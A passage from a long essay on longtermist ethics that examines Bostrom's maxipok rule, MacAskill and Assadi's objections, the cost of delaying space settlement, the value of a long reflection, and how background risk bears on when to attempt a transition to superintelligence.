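Bad futures are a bigger problem for maxipok. Most people who don't think a paradise ten times bigger would be ten times better may well think a hell ten times bigger would be ten times worse. So there may be a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad. If one happy solar system comes close to the upper limit, a future that fills all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as that one system is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which a defender of maxipok can hardly welcome. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought vast numbers of lives of suffering were unlikely, because beings who preferred not to live could end their lives. But a regime cruel enough to create such beings could also prevent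 them from doing so.

The third defence is that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. They count the best uses as far better if, roughly, the other good uses that are likely to occur are worth on average less than a thousandth as much. In that case, even a pleasant civilization would achieve almost nothing by comparison if it never made valorium.

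The value of the future depends on what people are likely to make, so it isn't enough to say that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars, but General Motors still makes cars. There is little evidence about how valuable the things future people make are likely to be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasure does too.

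Intuitions about gambles also count against the idea. Suppose people can choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble that gives them a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and ten neutral years otherwise. If the best possible experience were over a thousand times better than those moments, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Yet the guarantee seems better to MacAskill and Assadi, or at least not clearly worse. But people may be bad at imagining experiences they have never had, and human brains did not evolve to reach the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

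Even if valorium exists, appealing to it is an awkward way to defend leaving values for later. Almost every surviving civilization would then count as a failure, and a high chance of an okay outcome would require someone to identify the best use of resources and choose it, so maximizing the probability of an okay outcome would largely mean working on values.

### Divided resources and uncertain theories

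A future could also fall between the extremes because different groups want different things. Suppose people who make the best use of resources control 30 percent of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 0.30, where the best possible future is worth 1. Raising their share to 31 percent would add 0.01, provided humanity survives. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would add only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, because the future it protects is worth less than the best one. One person can also divide her resources this way, spending part on doing good and part on herself.

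One commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy. Some groups would do well and others badly, but these differences would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most. But averaging removes differences due to luck, not influences that all the groups share. If everyone leaves Earth with slightly better moral views, the average will be higher however many groups there are.

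MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether civilizations converge, whether value has a limit, or how good valorium would be. Someone who gives some probability to Dichotomy and some to a smoother range of futures should therefore give some probability to futures of middling value.

They admit that this is too quick, because the stakes may be higher if Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50 percent chance and can fund one of two projects. The first reduces extinction risk by one percentage point. The second makes surviving futures 3 percent better if Dichotomy is false and does nothing if it is true. If a good future is worth 1 either way and survival is nearly certain, the first project is worth 0.01 and the second about 0.015. But if a good future is worth 100 when Dichotomy is true, the first project is worth 0.505 and the second is still worth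 about 0.015.

The third defence does raise the stakes like this on some ways of comparing value between moral theories. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning leads to absurd results. If a theory on which the best use is a thousand times better than the rest deserves extra weight, so does a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and then one on which it is ten billion times better. Nobody can justify becoming a hundred times less confident at each step, so the most extreme theories would decide everything. This problem is serious, but it affects many decisions under moral uncertainty and does not show that the stakes are equal.

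### Whether anything but catastrophe lasts

Someone who rejects Dichotomy could still defend maxipok by arguing that the effects of anything short of existential catastrophe eventually fade. Wars, revolutions and changes in morality may make no predictable difference after a million years, however important they look at the time.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument, taken to its conclusion, supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If even a worldwide dictatorship would eventually fade, the only thing to prevent is the extinction of civilization. An AI takeover might not count as such an extinction even if it killed every human, because a civilization that began with humans would continue.

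They also think the claim is false, because they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. One route to lock-in is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. A government could have such a system enforce a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check its current goals against the originals for changes. Another route is space settlement. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely.

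A temporary advantage may be enough to secure permanent power. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and during those twenty years acquires AI that can keep his regime in place permanently. So an election or a coup could have permanent effects even if nobody involved intended them.

On the EA Forum, a commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that even an AI with fixed values would keep pursuing the same things, because it would learn new facts and the meanings of the concepts in its values might shift. This is a reason to doubt that lock-in would be perfect. But the case for maxipok requires almost all early differences to disappear, and a civilization that slowly drifted away from a bad constitution could end up somewhere equally bad. MacAskill and Assadi's estimate of the probability is a judgement,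 not a calculation, but even if the figure were much lower, some trajectory changes would still be worth considering.

### What a defender of maxipok can still say

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* made this point in reply to the phrase "if Maxipok is false". The test of a heuristic is how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. The commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger principle than Bostrom would have accepted, and had not shown that people who followed their advice would do better on average.

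The commenter also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that keep a civilization from the best outcomes may leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. This view fits Bostrom's reply to Beckstead and covers many cases, including most permanent tyrannies.

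It does not cover the strong world government, which reduces value by only 5 percent. Small losses like this add up, although a defender can say that such cases are rare. Fourteen separate lock-ins that each removed 5 percent of the remaining value would leave 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent, of the original value. None would be a catastrophe alone, so a follower of maxipok would have no reason to resist any of them.

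The best practical argument for maxipok may be that people can cooperate on it. Another commenter observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. A rival may also see an attempt to improve the world's trajectory as an attempt to take control of it.

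A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's newsletter complained instead that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. People disagree, for example, about whether to slow AI development or press on in the hope of making AI safe before someone less careful builds it. If this counts against maxipok, it counts at least as much against the alternative, because a new institution's effects on the next million years are harder to foresee than its effects on the risk of a pandemic.

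### What the survivors would need

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-term future should work on any event where decisions could change that future's expected value by at least 0.1 percent. They recommend postponing some irreversible decisions, for instance by writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, or by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. If lock-in will happen anyway, they want power to be widely distributed and moral discussion to happen first. Most of these measures leave open what people will eventually decide is good.

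*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay posted on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from premises much closer to Bostrom's. It accepts that civilizations with good ways of making decisions would probably end up in roughly equally good futures. But a great future requires many correct decisions, and a civilization is very unlikely to make them all by luck. If it faced twenty decisions and had an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, it would have about a 1 percent chance of getting them all right. Avoiding existential catastrophe is therefore not sufficient for a great future, though it is necessary.

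On this account, the survivors also need "good reflective governance", meaning ways of thinking and starting values that are good enough for a civilization to find its own way to something great. Once established, it might last, because people who make decisions well will try to leave their successors at least as well equipped to do so. The essay therefore adds a second goal to maxipok, that of making the world more likely to reach this condition. It avoids the term "long reflection" because the thinking might continue indefinitely and never form a separate period.

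Reflection alone is not enough, because a thoughtful dictator could reason carefully for centuries from a starting point that leaves out something valuable, and he might be as hard to remove as a good government. Since nobody yet knows everything that good reflection requires, the essay advises against committing to a particular design. It recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity in the meantime, and studying what good reflective governance would involve before anyone has to set it up.

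People must also act on what they learn from reflection. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that, if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, most of the value of the future will depend on whether a comprehensive process of reflection takes place and what share of resources people then use according to its results. Even a perfect moral inquiry might secure little more than a tenth of the possible value if people applied its results to only a tenth of the universe's resources.

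Bostrom had said something similar in his reply to Beckstead. He thought a promising goal was a civilization that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well where possible, and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises. So even he did not rely entirely on good enough civilizations finding the optimal track by themselves.

Followers of maxipok can postpone the question of which values are good if survivors tend to discover good values and act on them. The arguments for this are weak, so anyone who wants to postpone the question also has to protect people's ability to answer it, including their freedom to argue about morality and enough shared power to act on what they conclude. A government that ended the risk of extinction but permanently banned moral argument might still produce an okay outcome, but it would also have settled the question of values for everyone who came after.

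## What delay costs, and why safety outranks speed

Working out what is good takes time, and the stars keep burning in the meantime. Whether humanity can accept the delay depends on how much it would lose by waiting. Bostrom tried to calculate that loss in "Astronomical Waste", starting from an estimate that the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković published in 2002.

### Ćirković's estimate

Astronomers had recently discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating when Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, imagined a civilization that makes much the same discovery. Its astronomers at first believe that the civilization will be able to reach more and more of the universe forever, so its people see no reason to hurry. Then the astronomers learn that the expansion is accelerating and that distant galaxies will pass permanently out of reach. From then on, Ćirković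 wrote, there could be "no more leisurely activities", and the civilization had better start settling other stars soon.

He then asked how many lives humanity loses by starting late. He assumed that people would eventually use all the energy of the Local Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that a delay would change only the starting date. Until then, the stars' energy radiates into space unused. By his calculation, a century of that starlight could power the processing of about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information at the temperature of deep space. He supposed that a civilization could use a tenth of this, or 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits, and he used the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure of 10²³ bits for the complexity of a human being. Dividing the first number by the second gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century.

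That last division is questionable, because Dyson's figure seems to be closer to the entropy a person produces in a moment than over a lifetime. A human body gives off about 100 watts, which at body temperature is 10²³ bits of entropy roughly every three seconds. A hundred years at that rate produces about 10³² bits, which would reduce the loss to about 5 × 10³⁷ lives per century.

Bostrom instead objected that the estimate was a poor lower bound because no known technology could come close to using the energy so thoroughly.

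### Bostrom's estimate

To get a safer figure, Bostrom counted only technologies that somebody had at least outlined in the literature. His calculation has four steps:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer that draws its power from one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The computers could therefore run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.
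- If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom rounded this up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, he made a second estimate with biological people only. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, slightly more than live around ours today, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then mean over 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

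The two estimates differ by a factor of a million billion. This did not matter to Bostrom, because his argument depends only on both numbers being huge. He could have made them much bigger by counting more of the universe, but he thought that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that no other civilization will settle parts of it before we arrive.

Lost lives are a loss of value only on three moral premises. The first is that the lives would have been worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since people commonly think that most lives are worth living even now, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. The second is aggregation, meaning that one person's welfare counts just as much when many other people are also happy. The third is that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

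People who value friendship, noble character or art, and not only pleasure, can accept these premises. Bostrom also thought the premises could be loosened. Someone who values variety might think the billionth symphony adds less than the first, but she will still regard the loss as enormous if some significant part of what she values keeps adding up.

Taken alone, the estimate seems to favor settling space as fast as possible. An engineer whose work brought settlement forward by one second would add over 10¹³ lives even on the biological estimate. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today, and far more than any doctor or famine relief worker could save.

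### The break-even delay

The engineer's achievement matters so much only if humanity eventually reaches the stars. In an existential catastrophe, humanity would lose every second of the future, not just one. Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can realistically affect last for years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

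Bostrom did not show how he got this figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the future will last T years if settlement starts now, that it will produce the same value, v, in each of those years, and that it ends on a fixed date. If the chance of reaching this future is p, its expected value is

p × T × v.

Now suppose that a precaution raises the chance to p + r but delays the start by D years. The expected value becomes

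(p + r) × (T − D) × v.

The two are equal when

D = T × r/(p + r).

This is the break-even delay. Any shorter delay is worth accepting for the sake of the extra safety.

Let T be one billion years and r be 0.01, or one percentage point. If the precaution raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, the break-even delay is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01/1, or exactly 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent, the break-even delay is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01/0.51, or about 19.6 million years. From 10 to 11 percent, it is about 91 million years. One percentage point can justify a longer delay when humanity's prospects are worse, because it is then a larger share of the chance of success. Bostrom's "over 10 million years" therefore holds for any starting chance below 99 percent, if the future would last at least a billion years.

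In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord derives almost the same rule more generally. He graphs the value humanity produces at each moment and treats the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward shifts the curve to the left, while reducing a near-term risk multiplies the whole area. If humanity spends most of its time on a high plateau, bringing progress forward is better only when the time gained, as a share of humanity's lifespan, is larger than the proportional rise in its chance of survival from reducing risk. In a future of a million years, a one-year head start is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in that chance. Ord guesses that gaining the year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, and he thinks the improvement in safety would be much easier.

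Existential risk also outweighs delay over shorter periods. In an example from the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, which draws on an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano, humanity spends the next decade without settling space and faces a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe during it. The delay loses perhaps a billionth of all the value humanity could attain, while the expected loss from the risk is a thousandth, a million times more. The entry also notes that people often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, although Bostrom used it to mean the loss from delay, which he argued should be a lower priority than safety.

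Bostrom argued that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", because even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. This is slightly exaggerated. With p at 0.5 and T at a billion years, a precaution that delays settlement by ten years has to raise the chance of success by about five parts in a billion to be worthwhile. That threshold is so low that speed is hardly ever the better choice. If a laboratory could bring settlement forward by ten years but would add one chance in a million of extinction, the expected loss would be at least a hundred times the gain.

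### What cosmic expansion takes away

Some of the universe is moving out of humanity's reach, and Ord (2021) calculates how much in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The formula omits this loss and counts only the time humanity loses by starting late.

Space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today can never reach anything that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the limit.

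The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year. Each year its volume falls by about one part in 5 billion, and roughly three galaxies become unreachable. Ord asks whether this is a reason to rush and answers, "Not really." The volume would take 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. Humanity would have lost about 20 percent of the galaxies after a billion years and about 80 percent after 10 billion. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

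Ćirković and Ord considered much the same physics, but Ćirković concluded that humanity could no longer take its time, while Ord saw little reason to hurry. They disagreed because Ćirković focused on the absolute loss from delay and Ord on the relative loss. Losing three galaxies a year is terrible by any ordinary standard. But anyone who wants to maximize the expected total has to multiply the benefit of extra safety by the same vast future, so only the proportions affect the decision. A year's delay makes up for the loss if it increases humanity's chance of setting out, or the speed of its ships, by one part in 5 billion.

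Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that accelerates the universe's expansion has a constant density. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, these limits may not apply. When he wrote, observations were consistent with the standard model to within about 10 percent on the relevant measure.

Ord's result favours waiting more than the calculation with a billion-year future does. If the expansion of the universe were the only source of loss from delay, raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent would justify a wait of about 100 million years.

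### The price of 10,000 years of thought

The formula also applies to a delay for deliberation. Suppose humanity pauses for 10,000 years to work out what is good before it settles the galaxy. If the future lasts a billion years, the pause takes up one part in 100,000 of it. If the chance of a good outcome would be 50 percent without the pause, raising it to 50.0005 percent makes up for the lost time.

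| Length of pause | Share of a billion-year future lost | Rise from a 50 percent chance that makes up for this loss | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% | 0.000005 percentage points | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.2% |
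| 100 million years | 10% | 5.6 percentage points | 2% |

The last column uses Ord's rate of loss. A million years is the length that MacAskill once suggested for a long reflection.

Bostrom did not draw this inference in 2003. He was comparing faster technology with safer technology, and defined safety as the probability that colonization will eventually happen. That definition leaves out whether the colonists would have good values. To apply his formula to deliberation, p has to stand for the chance that the future goes well, not just the chance that colonization happens. The arithmetic is the same, but the new p is much harder to estimate because people can disagree about what going well means. The pause could also be worth the delay if it made the futures in which humanity survives slightly better.

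Bostrom came closer to the idea of a long reflection in 2013, when he warned against judging a mature civilization by its early output. He wrote that a "brief delay" before it puts its resources to near-optimal use matters less than getting onto the right course, and that even several million years would count as brief. He also thought that some temporary loss of welfare might be worth accepting for a slightly more efficient use of resources in the long run. He did not suggest there that humanity should spend some of those millions of years deciding what the near-optimal use is, though a reader could easily ask whether it should.

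The relatively small loss from delay does not show that deliberation would achieve anything. If humanity argued for 10,000 years and ended up with the values it would have chosen anyway, it would have wasted 10⁴⁰ lives by Bostrom's larger estimate. The calculation also leaves out any risk added by waiting. An added existential risk of one in 100,000 over the whole 10,000 years would double the expected loss.

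It also matters that the future is long. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) mentions that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, a billion years if it lasted until Earth became uninhabitable, and trillions if it lasted until stars stopped forming. In a future of 200,000 years, a pause of 10,000 years would use up 5 percent of humanity's remaining time. To make up for that, the chance of a good outcome would have to rise from 50 percent to about 52.6 percent. It isn't absurd to hope for that from 10,000 years of thought, but the improvement is no longer trivial. Someone who expects humanity to remain on Earth and die out like other species should want a much shorter reflection.

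### Does value flow steadily?

The formula also assumes that humanity would produce the same value every year. A civilization spreading through space would probably start small and grow. Ord suggests that its resources might increase with the cube of time, because the volume of a sphere increases with the cube of its radius. Most of the value then comes near the end, and if the end date is fixed, a late start removes some of the most valuable years. The total value is proportional to T⁴, so a short delay loses about four times as large a share of it as it would if humanity produced the same value every year. A rise from 50 to 51 percent would make up for a delay of about 5 million years instead of 19.6 million. The 10,000-year pause would still lose only four parts in 100,000.

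Exponential growth would change the answer. If value grew by 1 percent a year until the end, a one-year delay would make every later year about 1 percent worse, and a one-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of only a year or two. Ord doubts that value could grow like this for very long. By his figures, humanity now uses about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, and all the starlight in the affectable universe amounts to about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. If its energy use grew by 1 percent a year, humanity would need all of that starlight in less than 8,000 years, long before it could have left its own galaxy. Value would then have to keep growing exponentially without any more energy.

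Discounting the future has the same effect as exponential growth. If welfare counts for 1 percent less each year, a rise from 50 to 51 percent in the chance of survival again justifies a delay of only about two years. Bostrom said in 2003 that his conclusion could hold under some discounting. This is plausible for the claim that humanity is wasting an enormous amount, but the claim about 10 million years holds only if the discount rate is no more than a few billionths per year.

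But there are good reasons not to discount welfare at all. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because an extra dollar usually does less for someone who is richer. Neither reason applies to welfare. Ord also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent about when a benefit arrives if it goes to someone else, such as a child or a later generation. An impatient person may prefer one treat now to two next year, but she would struggle to explain why a stranger's happiness matters less if he is born later.

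Whether delay is a loss may depend on what ends civilization. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord's essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes an end that comes on a fixed date from one that humanity brings on itself. If the sun or an asteroid will end civilization on a given date, a year's delay means one more year at today's level of progress and one fewer at the final level, which may be far higher. But suppose civilization will end soon after someone discovers a technology that nobody can survive. Delaying all progress by a year would postpone that discovery too. Humanity would have as many good years as before, plus an extra one like the present, so the delay would be a benefit as long as life today is worth living.

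Bostrom's argument assumes that the end comes at a fixed time, however fast humanity develops. This is reasonable for galaxies and stars, whose loss doesn't depend on our progress. But if humanity is more likely to destroy itself at a certain stage of development than to run out of time, the formula overstates how much is lost through delay.

Bostrom's figures for lost lives may also be too high because they count starlight as lost unless people use it at once. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7 percent of its mass into light. A civilization that learned to exploit this would still have nearly all of its fuel after a million years.

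A civilization might even do better by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. By Ord's figures, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation in about 500 billion years as it does now. He adds that some physicists have questioned the idea and that it may be impossible to build reliable computers for such low temperatures. Bostrom also mentioned the possibility in 2013, and said that the ideal might be to postpone consumption for as long as possible. If so, most of the waste he described ten years earlier is not waste, though the galaxies that slip out of reach would still be a loss.

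### Doubts about aggregation and tiny probabilities

Many people don't think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Rejecting aggregation in this way weakens Bostrom's argument, but it weakens the case for speed more than the case for safety. Suppose that after the first hundred million years of flourishing, further years add almost nothing. Starting 10,000 years late in a billion-year future would then lose almost none of the future's value, because humanity would still have far more time than it needed, while dying out this century would still lose all of it. People who hold this view need not accept that reducing existential risk outweighs all other good causes, since the future is no longer worth so much more than the present.

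In 2013 Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, whose view does not involve adding up lives. Adams saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping ones, that includes the search for knowledge, the development of artistic traditions and the hope for a more just society. On this view extinction is bad because it cuts the project off, but there is no reason to care about losing three galaxies a year to delay. A pause to think about where the project should go could be part of it, especially since Adams included philosophical understanding among its aims. He also valued continuity, though, so he might have objected to a pause that made people abandon inherited traditions.

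People who accept aggregation may still distrust it at this scale. In a comment on one of his own posts, Beckstead said his method extends reasoning that works well in ordinary situations to very strange ones. He admitted that it might break down there, but he still gave the extension more weight than the alternatives. That seems reasonable for ranking safety over speed, which does not depend on exact numbers, but it is a weak basis for choosing a pause of 19 million years over one of 5 million.

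Some philosophers raise a separate objection, that it is irrational to let a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit decide what we do. Bostrom's phrase "even the slightest effect" is open to this objection. A change of one percentage point is large enough to avoid it, since people act on smaller probabilities when they buy insurance or wear seat belts. When one compares safety with speed, the size of the future is also the same on both sides and cancels out, as T and v do when one compares shares of the total, so the case for putting safety first does not depend on an astronomical number of lives.

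The pause of 10,000 years is more vulnerable, because raising the chance of a good outcome by as little as 1 in 200,000 could make up for the delay. Someone who ignores any chance smaller than 1 in 100,000 would count the lost years but not that benefit, so she could support the pause only if she expected it to do more. That condition is undemanding, since it is hard to see why anyone would propose 10,000 years of moral inquiry if it would not make a good future even one percentage point more likely.

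Safety outranks speed when people have at least some idea which actions are safer. It is not enough that a precaution might affect risk, because it could raise the risk or lower it. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of survival by one percentage point. Its expected effect on safety is zero, so the only remaining difference is the delay it causes, which is a reason against it.

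### Delaying technology and delaying a commitment

As his subtitle, "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", indicates, Bostrom calculated the loss from reaching the stars later because the technology comes later. Deliberation about values need not cause this loss. People can go on curing diseases, building telescopes and improving spacecraft while they debate what should be done with the galaxy. They need to avoid only those uses of technology that would settle the debate permanently.

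Conversely, a government could ban all new technology and moral philosophy for 10,000 years. Society would suffer all the losses from delay and learn nothing. The benefit of a pause comes from what people do during it, which is why Forethought's essay distinguishes progress in general from progress of particular kinds. If advancing everything at once turned out to bring humanity's end closer, people might do better to advance moral and institutional progress while perhaps delaying science, technology and economic growth.

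In principle, a civilization could start gathering resources before it knew what to do with them. It might send out machines to secure matter in distant galaxies and leave it alone until they received instructions, while people on Earth took their million years to think. That could avoid most of the losses to cosmic expansion.

But gathering resources may already be a commitment. Whoever controls the machines would have great power over the result, and a settlement millions of light years away would be hard to correct. Ord expects that a civilization spread over such distances would struggle to keep its goals in harmony. An order to a galaxy 50 million light years away would take at least 50 million years to arrive, and the settlers might no longer care about the question by then. He thinks it would be important to start distant outposts in a good direction before they lose contact for ever.

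How much we lose by deliberating depends on which steps are reversible. A cure for cancer commits nobody to a view about the far future, so withholding it during the deliberation would be pointless. The first ships to other galaxies may have to wait, if the people who send them would in effect be deciding whose values prevail there. Delaying that commitment means delaying the ships themselves, which on Ord's figures would lose us about three galaxies a year.

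## When waiting is itself dangerous

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years measures only the time humanity loses by starting late, assuming that humanity will still exist when the delay ends. This assumption is small for a delay of ten years but becomes very large if the pause lasts 10,000.

Let h be the background risk, the chance per year of existential catastrophe while humanity waits, and suppose it stays constant. Humanity then survives one year with probability 1 − h and t years with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. When h is small, this is almost exactly

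e^(−ht),

where e is about 2.718. The formula gives these chances of surviving a wait:

| Background risk per year | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

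Waiting 10 million years loses less than 1 percent of humanity's prospects only if the background risk is below about one in a billion per year. The present risk is probably much higher. Bostrom noted in 2013 that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, or 9.5 percent per century. If that rate continued, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a 10,000-year pause.

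Nature alone is less dangerous. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of natural disasters ending humanity's existence is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Even at that upper limit, humanity would have a 98.9 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving 10 million years would be about 1 in 100,000, so a wait of that length would call for protection against natural disasters as well as the dangers we create.

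If the future lasts T years, each year of delay uses up 1/T of that time and adds a risk h of losing the future. If T is a billion, the danger reduces the future's expected value more than the lost time does whenever h is above one in a billion. If h is one in a million, a 10,000-year pause loses about 1 percent of that value to danger and only 0.001 percent to lost time.

This comparison should include only the risks that humanity could escape by acting sooner. If a disaster would be just as likely after people had settled the galaxy, waiting on Earth does not make it any worse.

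### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Risk estimates for a century do not translate directly into a value of h, because much of the danger may come from particular events. According to the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, the distinction between these two kinds of risk apparently originated in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in a certain condition. For example, without any means of deflecting asteroids, humanity is more likely to suffer an impact by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, arises when humanity moves from one condition to another, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

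State risks are a reason to hurry. Transition risks are not in themselves a reason to hurry or to wait, but waiting helps if people use the time to make the transition safer. According to the entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks tend to be transition risks. Nuclear arsenals are an exception, since they are man-made but pose a state risk: a nuclear war could start in any year that they exist.

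A pause can avoid one kind of danger while prolonging exposure to another. Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity when somebody first uses it, and other dangers have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year. Postponing the technology for 105 years without making it safer exposes humanity to about a 10 percent risk from those other dangers, and the technology's own 10 percent risk remains.

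### When to stop waiting

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that every path open to people deciding about advanced AI is risky, including doing without it. He mentions a minimalist model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, in which humanity faces a background risk until it builds a superintelligent system. Humanity then achieves its full potential if the system has the right goals and goes extinct if it doesn't. The only aim is to maximize the chance of success, so the model, like maxipok, ignores differences among good outcomes.

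Let P(t) be the chance that the transition goes well if humanity attempts it after t years. The overall chance of success, W(t), is the chance of surviving that long multiplied by P(t). A prime marks the rate of change per year:

W(t) = e^(−ht) × P(t)

W′(t) = e^(−ht) × [P′(t) − h × P(t)]

Waiting helps as long as the second line is positive, meaning that P′/P, the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe transition, is greater than h, the background risk. Humanity should stop waiting when the two are equal.

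Suppose the danger of the transition falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting stops improving the chance of success when the remaining danger falls to 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 1 percent. If the danger starts at 50 percent, reaching that point takes about 39 years. Humanity then has about a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if it had gone ahead at once. But a government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance per year of being destroyed in a war, and cares mainly about its own survival, would go ahead when the danger was still about 9 percent.

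The same rule can apply to a long reflection if P is the chance that humanity chooses good values. Suppose P is now 50 percent and each year of reflection removes a thousandth of the remaining chance of error, which therefore halves about every 700 years.

| Background risk per year | Best length of reflection | Chance of error remaining | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 50% | 50% |
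| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 years | 9% | 77% |
| 1 in a million | 6,200 years | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 13,100 years | 0.0001% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows how fast moral inquiry removes errors, and it might stop making progress after a few centuries, in which case humanity should end the pause sooner. Still, in the first row, people who learn this slowly and face the Stern Review's level of risk should not pause at all, even though they are as likely as not to choose badly. If they removed errors ten times as fast, or cut the background risk to a tenth, their best chance of success would rise to 77 percent.

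Binder's model also implies that if the background risk is constant, humanity should eventually attempt the transition, however dangerous it remains. Humanity would otherwise be certain to die out, and any chance of success is better than none. The conclusion does not hold if humanity can reduce the background risk towards zero by some other means.

### The case for growth

A group of economic models suggests that humanity might reduce the risk by growing faster. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that became a working paper in 2020, divides the economy into consumption, C, and safety, H. The yearly risk is

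a constant × C^ε ÷ H^β.

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is 1 and β is 0.8, doubling both consumption and safety raises the risk by about 15 percent, while doubling safety alone cuts it by about 43 percent.

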